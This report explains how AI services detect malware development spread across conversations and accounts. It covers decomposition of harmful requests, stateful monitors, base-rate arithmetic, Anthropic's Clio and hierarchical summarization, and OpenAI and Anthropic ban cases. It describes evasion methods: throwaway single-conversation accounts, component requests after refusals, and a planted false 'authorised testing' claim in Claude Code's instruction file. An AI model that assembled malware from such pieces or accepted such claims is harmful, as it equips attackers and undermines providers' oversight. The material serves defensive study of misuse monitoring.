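# Detecting malware development across conversations and accounts on AI services

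## Why a single request does not reveal malware being built

AI services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write and debug code for anyone with an account. Nearly all of that code is harmless, but a few users want malware, such as programs that steal passwords, lock files for ransom or give an outsider control of a machine. AI developers train their models to refuse open requests for such programs, and they run automated checks on requests and replies. People who build malware with these services therefore often split the task into requests that each look like ordinary programming, which researchers call decomposition. In response, AI developers have begun to examine whole conversations, an account's history or activity across many accounts, and they ban the people they judge to be behind the malware.

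### Ordinary parts, harmful purpose

One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes malware as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process that will have adverse impact" on a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition depends on intent and permission, and it lists no forbidden functions. Password managers and password stealers both read stored passwords. A backup program goes through every file on a disk and encrypts copies of them, which is also most of what ransomware does. The legitimate and malicious programs differ in who runs them, on whose machine and with whose consent, none of which has to appear in the code.

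The same holds for low-level operating system functions. *Native API*, an entry in the public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, covers the functions that start processes and access memory and devices. The operating system calls these functions when it boots and during routine work, and attackers call them too.

Some of the code in malware looks innocent. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018) collected the source code of 456 malware samples dating from 1975 to 2016. The samples were similar in complexity and ease of maintenance to nine open-source projects, including Git and the Apache web server, so code quality does not help to identify malware. *The MalSource Dataset* also reports a manual classification of 200 code passages that different malware samples shared. Of these, 64 were general-purpose code for handling executable file formats, network protocols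 such as HTTP, or calls to the operating system. Another 96 were openly malicious, such as code for infecting files or spreading, 17 hindered analysis by antivirus software, and 23 were shared data such as lists of common passwords.

About a third of the shared passages would pass as ordinary programming, but more than half probably would not if someone asked for them outright. Literal copying from legitimate software was rarer. Calleja and colleagues found it in four of the ten open-source projects they checked, mostly in zlib, a widely used compression library. The samples are also old, and most are classical viruses. The study supports the modest claim that a malware project contains a good deal of work that nobody could object to in isolation, along with work that is easier to recognise as malicious. Splitting that more recognisable work into smaller requests makes it look more ordinary.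 OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), about one group that the company banned, describes some of the code the group obtained as "not inherently malicious".

Finished programs are easier to tell apart than requests for code. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) describes a test in which researchers compressed and encrypted files with 7-Zip, a common archiving tool, and logged the system functions it called. None of the operations used the functions most typical of ransomware, and the highest ransomware score among them was 1 out of 18. The paper warns that the result depends on how a program is written and that ransomware could come to imitate harmless tools. Because archiving tools can resemble ransomware, *A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (2026) includes WinRAR, WinZip and 7-Zip, with encryption switched on, among its harmless test samples.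 These detection methods require a running program, but an AI service may have only a request for a function that encrypts a folder, made before any program exists.

Security work also makes single requests hard to judge, because defenders legitimately ask for things that attackers want. Requests that serve defenders or ordinary programmers as well as attackers are called dual-use. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle such requests, takes 430 tasks from vulnerable software repositories and divides each into three phases: a security analysis that explains the flaw, a proof of concept that shows someone can trigger it, and an exploit that uses it for an offensive result, such as running code on the victim's machine. The phases differ in how much they help an attacker, so a single request does carry some information. That information is weak because testers whom companies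 hire to attack their own systems also write exploits, and because public repositories use the labels "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, so the user's choice of word reveals little.

### Checks with and without memory

The automated check that takes the least compute is a stateless classifier, which evaluates the current request or reply without using earlier ones. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier activity and uses it to evaluate the current request.

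In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a classifier detects misuse when it judges each prompt without seeing the others. They wrote hard questions on biology and cybersecurity that safety-trained models refuse, and had another model break them into innocent-looking sub-questions. They did the same with questions on neighbouring topics that models answer freely. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, scored an AUC of 0.60 at telling the two sets of sub-questions apart. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The same classifier reached 0.71 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering the harmful question whole. Training it on examples of the sub-questions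 it would face raised its score on them from 0.60 to 0.76.

The researchers then added memory to the monitor. For each simulated user, who had sent between 10 and 400 prompts, it stored up to 30 of the most suspicious and passed them together to a classifier. With a larger model, Llama-3-70B, as the classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small model it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so memory helps mainly when the classifier can make sense of the stored prompts. False alarms still rose steeply when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's traffic. The tests used exam-style questions, not software projects, so the exact figures may not carry over to malware, though their ordering probably does.

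Stateful monitors differ in how wide a record they keep:

- A conversation-level monitor keeps one conversation, or one agent session, in which a model works through a long task using software tools. Its record ends when the user opens a new chat.
- An account-level monitor keeps everything done under one account. It covers the new chat but not a second account.
- A cross-account monitor compares or groups activity from different accounts. For this the service needs some sign that the accounts belong together, such as a shared payment method or the same unusual code turning up in both.

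Even the widest record covers only a linkable group, meaning the requests that a service can tell belong together. The access coalition, meaning the people who receive and combine the answers, may also have answers to requests outside that group.

A service chooses how to act on a monitor's output separately from how the monitor works. It can block the reply, which has to happen within seconds and withholds only one answer, whether the user is a harmless programmer or a malware developer. It can flag the activity so that an investigator reads the record before anyone acts, but this takes staff time and exposes a customer's conversations to a stranger. Or it can restrict or ban the account. A ban can wait until the record is long, and it stops everything the person does under that account, so a wrongful ban does the most damage. A signal strong enough to justify one of these measures may be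 far too weak to justify another.

### Why most alarms are false

How much to trust a monitor's alarm depends on three quantities. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate, which people tend to forget but which usually matters most, is the share of all activity that is harmful.

Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The figures are illustrative; no service has published them as its own. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of 10,089 alarms, 90 are right:

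90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Better recall hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct, which would stay under 1% even if the monitor caught all 100. Reducing false positives helps more, raising that share to about 8% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and to nearly half at 0.01%.

Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson also worried that people would stop trusting the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people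 lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false, though he noted that nobody had tested this in computer security.

Attackers' use of legitimate commands already installed on a computer is a closer parallel to the dual-use coding request. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for such malicious commands. It produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected, and they attributed the excess to the base rate. They still advised accepting many false alarms and having analysts review them, because tightening the detector risks missing real attacks. That advice is sensible when an alarm leads to further review, but it would be bad for a system that bans people automatically.

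Separating harmful conversations from false alarms takes a lot of analysts' time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, assumes that one analyst can review 12 alerts an hour. He calculates that a detector that inspects every packet of a large network's traffic and wrongly flags 0.37% of them would require almost 37,000 analysts per shift. An AI service has far fewer conversations than a large network has packets, but at the same pace, analysts would still need about 840 hours to review the 10,089 alarms in the example above and find 90 harmful conversations. A long coding session may well take longer to understand than the five minutes per alert that this pace allows.

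The base rate also explains why results from test sets can mislead. Erbacher mentions a set of intrusion data in which 40% of the cases were attacks. On such a set, 98% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct, given the same recall and false positive rate. On a service where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than one in a hundred would be. Recall and the false positive rate can stay the same on the service if the test cases resemble the real ones, but the share of correct alarms still falls because harmful conversations are much rarer there.

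### What a longer record adds

A weak signal becomes more useful when a service can combine it with others. Suppose one user in 10,000 is building malware, and malware developers are three times as likely as harmless users to make a certain kind of request. The odds that a user is building malware start at 1 to 9,999, and each such request triples them, provided that within each group, one such request doesn't make another more or less likely.

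| Requests linked to one user | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is building malware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.80% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |

Five requests that are each weak evidence of malware development together raise its probability more than two-hundredfold. If the same person makes those requests from five accounts that the service cannot link, the probability for each account stays near 0.03%. The service has received the same evidence but cannot combine it. This is the reason to keep wider records, and it is why linking accounts matters as much as judging requests.

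Even at a probability of 2.4%, there are about 41 harmless users for every malware developer with such a record, so a ban at this point would mostly punish harmless users. Review is worth doing if missing one malware developer does more harm than about 41 needless reviews, which is probably how most people would judge serious malware. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar problem in intrusion detection. Hackers are so rare among users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

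The factor of three is invented, and real requests are not independent. Someone who asks how to read one Windows data structure will probably ask about a second, whatever the purpose, so the second request adds less evidence than the first. If the later requests merely repeat what the first one showed, the probability after five requests is still 0.03%. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Encrypting files, deleting backups and displaying a payment notice are each unremarkable, but few legitimate programs need all three, so the combination may count for more than the product of its parts. However, some security professionals build the same combination to test a client's defences. Multiplying the factors for nine linked requests would take the probability past 60%, but that result rests almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A service that banned people because of it would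 be relying more on the calculation than on what they had asked.

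## Reading many conversations together, 2024 to March 2025

An AI service that already runs a stateless classifier can look beyond single requests by counting how often each user triggers it. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the standard approach in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post from Anthropic. It needs little computing power, but the classifier reduces each exchange to a number. If ten requests each score zero, the total is zero, even if the user could combine the answers to build malware. Developers also train classifiers on harms they have listed in advance. Having staff read the unflagged traffic for other harms is impractical because there is too much of it and most of it is private and harmless.

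Anthropic built two systems that record both a score and a description of what users asked for. Clio, published in December 2024, sorts conversations from many users by topic, so it can serve as a cross-account monitor. The other, hierarchical summarization, is usually an account-level monitor and reports on what one user has been doing.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts from a random sample of conversations. An analyst can narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation concerns US politics, which a small Claude model answers for each one. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps that follow:

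1. **Extraction.** Clio records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. Claude models produce the others, including a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, summarises the user's overall request in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out personal details and proper nouns, to assume neither good nor bad faith, and to be specific about anything potentially harmful.
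2. **Embedding and clustering.** Another model converts each summary into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into k groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. There can be many thousands of groups. Anthropic does not publish k, because the figure could reveal how much coordinated activity might go unnoticed.
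3. **Description.** A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 most similar summaries from outside it. It writes a title of up to ten words and a two-sentence description that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours.
4. **Arrangement.** The larger model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Repeating this produces a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and thousands of narrow clusters at the bottom.

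Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by another facet, such as the concern score. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Extraction accounts for $45 of this because it is the only step in which a model reads every conversation. The estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per conversation, so long coding sessions would cost more.

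When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it removes private information in four steps. The first summaries leave it out, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the cluster descriptions leave it out again, and a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations, using a model to look for details that could identify a person or a small group. The model, which had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical histories from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its own service.

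Safety investigations use fewer of these protections. Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Without the ability to trace accounts, an investigator might find a suspicious cluster but could not ban anyone in it.

### What Clio's accuracy figures measure

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio in two ways. For the first three rows below, people reviewed Clio's output on real conversations, half chosen at random and roughly half flagged by Anthropic's safety classifiers. For the last row, the researchers had Claude write almost 39,000 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages and measured how often Clio put them in the right broad category.

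| What Clio got right | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Title of the cluster | 99% | 96% |
| Title of the broader category | 95% | 99% |
| Category of a synthetic conversation | 94% | 84% |

Random guessing would have put about 5% of the ordinary synthetic conversations in the right category. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy on concerning conversations partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or describing such material, and partly to overlap between categories. Claude's concern scores also put 200 real conversations in much the same order as human reviewers did (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be an identical ranking).

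These results show that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, but they don't measure recall or false positive rates for misuse, and they provide very little evidence about detecting decomposed malware. The flagged conversations in the human review had already set off a classifier on their last turn, and the synthetic ones covered openly objectionable subjects such as making illegal drugs. If a malware developer asks for a function that encrypts a folder, Clio can correctly summarise the request and group it with ordinary programming, but an analyst would learn nothing about the malware from this.

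The most common summarising error was that summaries of long conversations about several things sometimes left out some of the requests. The model usually kept the more harmful ones, which is sensible when one request is plainly harmful but less helpful when the evidence is a combination of requests that each look harmless.

Clio has also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. The researchers ran it on 500,000 conversations and compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures disagreed, one was probably wrong. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post announcing the system, mentions questions about security, networking and web scraping that the classifiers had mistaken for hacking attempts. The classifiers had also missed some prohibited content when users asked for it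 as a translation. A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers treated a Claude model's concern scores as the correct answers. An error that both systems share would not show up as a disagreement.

### Many accounts doing one thing

Clio's clearest successes involved groups of accounts doing the same thing. In late September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam with similarly structured prompts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, so Anthropic removed the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also describe a group that used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past software that looks for matching text, but Clio could still group them because it compares meanings.

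In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio cluster, citing the risk of punishing users who had broken no rules.

A decomposed malware project is nearly the opposite case, with one person asking for many different things. Clio groups conversations by what each one asks for, so it would probably put requests for code that encrypts files, code that contacts a server and the text of a payment notice in different clusters, each full of harmless requests from other people. The researchers did not test this. Clio should be more useful when many accounts are working on the same kind of malicious tool, or when someone states a malicious purpose in the conversation.

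Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge related limits. Clio cannot establish what a user intends, and it can miss misuse that someone spreads over requests to different models. It is also unsuited to finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. This is a serious gap for malware, because one capable developer can do a lot of damage. Clio does not cover some customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data. Finding no malware cluster is therefore weak evidence that nobody is building malware.

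### One user doing many things

Hierarchical summarization came out of a different problem, detecting misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Anthropic released this feature in October 2024, letting Claude look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Even a perfect classifier of single clicks could not distinguish the two, because the click looks the same in both cases. A record of the user's activity might distinguish them, because a tester and a click farm would click on different things, in different quantities.

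The system first summarises each interaction, which is one prompt and its reply. With computer use, an interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model condenses it to a few hundred tokens that cover what the user seems to want, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions for this step private to make the summariser harder to attack.

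Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's input at once, though the original interactions would not. A model reads them together, normally for one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns the usage to a harm tier, following written definitions and examples. The tier determines whether a person should look at the usage.

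A reviewer reads the usage summary first. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a safeguard, because the model that flagged the possible violation also chose which prompts to cite. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if the reviewer confirms the violation.

The system can also find harms that its instructions don't list, because the model is instructed to flag anything overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy components and precursor chemicals for explosives. This is encouraging, but it is only one example and a fairly obvious one. A new kind of malware, written in pieces that look like ordinary code, would be much harder to notice.

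For detecting decomposed malware, hierarchical summarization has an advantage over the experimental monitor that Brown and colleagues tested, which kept only the most suspicious prompts from each simulated user. Hierarchical summarization keeps something from every interaction, including pieces that look harmless on their own. A usage summary could therefore show that a user had requested the parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations, though a security tester's summary could look the same.

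### How Anthropic tested the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules, compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. The interactions came from real users and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to misuse a system. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues do not give the sample size. At 96%, a user with 100 interactions would have about four summaries too inaccurate to rely on, which is a good reason to check the originals before banning anyone.

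There is less evidence that the usage summaries are reliable, although decisions about accounts start from them. Sumers and colleagues call the summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". They compared the harm ratings with reviewers' judgements, calculating recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). They then adjusted the instructions to improve the results, but published no figures for either measure.

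Even published figures would probably overstate recall, because the reviewers read the summary first. If it described a malware project as routine software development, a reviewer would have little reason to open the original prompts and could count the case as harmless. The real traffic also contained few serious cases to learn from. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

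### Review after the fact and live blocking

Both systems analyse conversations that have already taken place, because Clio needs a collection to group and a usage summary needs a history to summarise. Human review then takes more time. A malware developer may have received working code well before anyone reads the report, and would still have it after being banned.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes live classifiers, which cover the earlier stage by running during a conversation. If one detects that a user may be trying to generate malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives along with the user's messages. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply altogether. These classifiers have to process trillions of tokens at a tolerable cost and without disrupting harmless users,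 so they cannot read through each account slowly, as a human reviewer can.

The slower systems can still improve how the live ones handle later conversations. Sumers and colleagues use their findings to decide where new classifiers are needed, and Clio's comparisons show which harmless topics the existing classifiers wrongly flag.

In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), its report for March 2025, Anthropic writes that both systems, together with classifiers, allowed it to "detect, investigate, and ban" the accounts in its case studies. One case involved a novice developing malware. In another, a user trying to break into security cameras had Claude rewrite a scraping toolkit, improve its interface and process posts from groups that trade in stolen login details. Anthropic noted that some of the techniques also had legitimate uses and that it had to consider the full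 context of the activity.

The report is good evidence that the combination was useful in real investigations, but it does not separate what the classifiers and the summaries each contributed. In some cases, a classifier may have flagged the user first and the summaries only saved investigators time, or the summaries may have found users the classifiers had missed. These possibilities have very different implications for how much malware development goes undetected, and a list of successful bans is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

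### Later use

In February 2025 Sumers and colleagues were extending hierarchical summarization to advanced cyber capabilities. By August 2025 Anthropic was using it to monitor potentially harmful cyber activity and identify concerns about particular accounts. This application is much closer to malware development than the original work on computer use.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to some outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and saw only aggregated results. When clusters of conversations reveal violations of its rules, Anthropic routinely passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, so the research can also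 produce leads for investigators.

Those leads need checking, because cluster descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. One cause is an instruction that slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Another is the wording of analysts' questions. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will do so even when nothing is wrong, so Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". An investigator who asked what malicious purpose each piece of code might serve would mostly get a long list of ordinary programmers.

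## Malware developers banned in 2024 and 2025

A lead from Clio or a usage summary still has to become a case against someone. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that does this work, the company describes six steps:

1. Detect concerning activity. The first signal may come from Anthropic's detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources.
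2. Investigate what the user was doing and by what methods.
3. Attribute the activity to a person or group, where the evidence allows.
4. Disrupt the activity by banning the accounts.
5. Strengthen classifiers, policies and product safeguards with the findings.
6. Share the findings with governments, partners or the public, when relevant.

In practice, the order of these steps varies. Anthropic has banned some accounts before their owners typed anything and others midway through an investigation. Investigators may identify only the owner's language or country, because they don't need a name to close an account. A threat actor is a person or group that investigators judge to be acting maliciously, whether or not they know who it is.

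Outside tips reduce how much a service has to establish from its own records. A service that has only the code must work out whether it is malware or ordinary programming. If a security company correctly reports that an account belongs to a known hacking group, the service can settle most of that question before anyone reads the code.

### The first published bans, 2024

OpenAI first reported terminations of this kind in February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts associated with five groups tied to governments: two to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft, whose security staff track such groups, helped OpenAI find them.

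Most of the groups' requests were unremarkable, such as translations, public information and help with basic scripts. Two groups made requests more closely related to malware. Salmon Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups, researched common ways to hide processes on a computer, and the Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm researched common ways for malware to evade detection. A computer security student might ask about either, so OpenAI probably based the bans on who was asking. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it closed, how long they had been active or what connected each one to its group. It acknowledged that it would not be able to stop all such misuse.

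Eight months later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) included three cyber cases. In one of them, described in OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the evidence of intent came from outside ChatGPT. In May 2024, a source that OpenAI considered credible told the company that a suspected China-based group was sending OpenAI employees emails with malware attached, posing as ChatGPT users who needed support. OpenAI analysed the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. Those accounts had asked about software vulnerabilities and how internet-wide scanners work, and had requested help with code for sending text messages. OpenAI banned them but did not disclose how many there were. Its investigators used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise the conversations.

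In another of the three cases, the code revealed the purpose. OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) describes an Iran-based group that wanted help debugging Android malware. The code in the group's prompts could collect a phone's contacts, call logs, screenshots and location. The group also asked for help with the server that would receive connections from compromised phones. It was developing a tool to collect details of Instagram users' followers, and apparently tried it on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. Some phone-monitoring software that parents install collects similar data, so the server and the choice of target are substantial further evidence of the group's purpose.

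The malware was still in development, so OpenAI saw parts of the operation before they were ready for use. OpenAI disabled the accounts it identified and published the internet domain the group had used for testing. It has not disclosed what first drew its attention to the accounts. The group's identity came from an outside assessment.

### A tip and a novice, early 2025

Another tip, from an industry partner, led OpenAI to find and ban accounts potentially linked to North Korean hacking groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes requests that mixed programming help with research into remote-access tools and cryptocurrency. While debugging code for Apple computers, one user included web addresses that hosted programs unknown to security vendors. People who want help debugging code often have to share it, including any addresses, names or settings it contains.

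Anthropic's March 2025 report describes a user whose progress over time was the evidence of their intent. They had limited programming skills and were developing two sets of tools. One began as a simple script generator and became a program with a graphical interface for producing malicious files that security software would not detect. The other was for finding and exposing people's private information, and came to include facial recognition and dark web searches. Anthropic banned the user but had no confirmation that anyone had deployed the malware.

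The account's history showed where the project was heading, which might not have been clear from a single conversation about one feature or repair. This is the clearest published example from early 2025 of what a longer record can add. But a request for files that antivirus software cannot detect is suspicious in itself, so investigators may have learned more from the history about how serious the project was than about whether it was malicious. Anthropic did not publish how long the project lasted or how many conversations it involved. It also did not publish when its systems first raised an alarm, so nobody outside the company can judge whether it intervened early or after most of the work was complete.

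### One conversation per account, or a few accounts for everything

Two OpenAI cases from later in 2025 involved Russian-speaking malware developers who organised their work in nearly opposite ways.

The first developer distributed malware inside a fake version of a popular tool that adds a crosshair to video games. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes how the developer registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Because each account contains only one conversation, an account-level monitor has no more data than a conversation-level monitor. Seeing the whole project required linking the accounts.

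OpenAI says its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" found the activity, but it doesn't explain how the process works. The process may have flagged one revealing conversation, which then led investigators to the rest. Some requests were fairly revealing, such as those for help with code that sent a notification when a new victim was compromised, and with changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus software. Alternatively, the process may have grouped the accounts first, by similar code or some other sign. Only the second possibility would show that a cross-account monitor can discover malware from pieces that each look harmless. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts there were or what linked them.

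OpenAI banned all the accounts it had linked to the activity. Some samples had already appeared on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products, so the malware was probably in use. However, OpenAI saw no evidence that it was widely distributed.

The second developer, whom OpenAI described in October 2025, used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, which record what someone types. The developer mostly asked for components instead, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI took the repeated work on the same code as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

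Repeated work on the same code is a good way to link conversations, but it's poor evidence of malice because most programmers do it. The refused requests are better evidence. If a user asks for a keylogger, is refused and then asks for code that reads stored browser passwords, the earlier request makes the later one more suspicious, but a classifier that checks each request separately would miss the connection. OpenAI also had evidence from Telegram, where it saw the developer post proof of the work in a channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups.

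OpenAI disabled all the accounts. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the developer capabilities unavailable from public sources, and it could not verify what happened to the code outside its service. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Telegram posts led it to the accounts or only confirmed what its monitoring had found. If the posts came first, the case provides little evidence about whether an account-level monitor could have found the developer without them.

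### Specialised accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the full October report, also covers a Korean-language group that seems to have divided its work by subject. Many of the accounts were active only during narrow periods, and each concentrated on one kind of task. Some of these tasks were ordinary, such as converting Chrome extensions to Safari or setting up virtual private networks on Windows servers. Other users in the cluster worked on extracting stored browser passwords and on phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing information or opening malicious files.

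If an account had been used only for work on Safari extensions, reading its complete history would not have helped much. OpenAI could interpret it by looking at the other accounts and at a report from the security company Trellix, which had connected similar activity to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI disabled all the accounts but declined to attribute them to North Korea on its own evidence. It hasn't disclosed how it determined that the accounts belonged together, so it is hard to know how confidently OpenAI could include an account with no suspicious activity.

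Some of the linking evidence was more concrete in a third case in the October report, in which a Chinese-language group used ChatGPT for phishing emails and for a program to control other people's computers. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, and parts of the code resembled malware that the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint had described. OpenAI judged the code competent but unsophisticated. It protected its communications with a single fixed encryption key. OpenAI banned these accounts too.

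OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" of dual-use requests, so it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. The October cases support that approach, but they also suggest that behaviour on the service is often not enough on its own, because OpenAI supported its conclusions with Telegram posts, an email address and other companies' research.

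### Anthropic's cases from August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a ransomware seller based in the UK, whom the company calls GTG-5004. The seller offered three products on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The cheapest was the ransomware itself, the next included a console for managing victims, and the most expensive was a tool for concealing programs from antivirus software. Anthropic believes the seller could not have written the encryption or the more technical Windows code without Claude.

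The seller appears to have used one account for the whole project, which is the easiest case for an account-level monitor. Early work covered encryption and basic evasion. Later the seller added code to hinder analysis and stop victims recovering their files, and then ways to deliver the malware and control it remotely. Each addition makes an innocent explanation less likely. The seller described the products as "for educational and research use only" while advertising them to criminals.

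Anthropic banned the account but doesn't say when. The seller had been active on the forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic also doesn't say how many buyers or victims there were, or whether it found the account through its own monitoring or through the advertisements.

The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer whom Anthropic discovered with Clio. The developer understood Windows well but relied on Claude to write malware, which posed as Zoom or as cryptocurrency trading software. The developer used Claude's website, its API and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Clio is weak at finding rare behaviour, so its success in leading Anthropic to a single developer counts in its favour. It would count for more if Anthropic had disclosed whether the conversations were openly about malware.

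Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code, with submissions from Russia, the UK and Ukraine. Anthropic would struggle to act in that time if it relied on Clio followed by human review. Anthropic describes how it found this developer but does not mention a ban.

Anthropic also reported two serious cases that its staff found through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators search for suspicious activity without waiting for an alarm. In one, a Chinese group used Claude over nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. In the other, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in one month. GTG-2002 also had Claude write malware disguised as Microsoft tools. The file of standing instructions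 that Claude Code read in every session included a false claim that the work was authorised security testing.

Anthropic banned the accounts associated with GTG-2002. In the Vietnamese case, it reports adding monitoring and sharing intelligence with the authorities. After both cases, it built new systems to detect similar activity, which suggests that its existing ones were inadequate. The two cases are some of the best public evidence that serious misuse can evade automated monitoring for some time.

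### A ban before the first prompt

The North Korean attempt in the August report left no conversations to examine. It came from someone connected with Contagious Interview, a campaign that targets software developers with fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. The person created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's automated system immediately banned two, and the person abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

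The evidence was that the accounts' sign-up data included internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already connected with North Korea. This check is quick and does not require interpreting dual-use requests, but it finds only threat actors who reuse known addresses or domains. It could also flag an innocent user who shares an address with one of them.

Anthropic presents the case as proof that such measures work. They did work against these four accounts, although the system directly caught only two. Anthropic can only guess what the group wanted from Claude. According to outside research that Anthropic mentions, the campaign continued without Claude, developing new malware and compromising over 140 victims.

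### GTG-1002: evidence from many sessions

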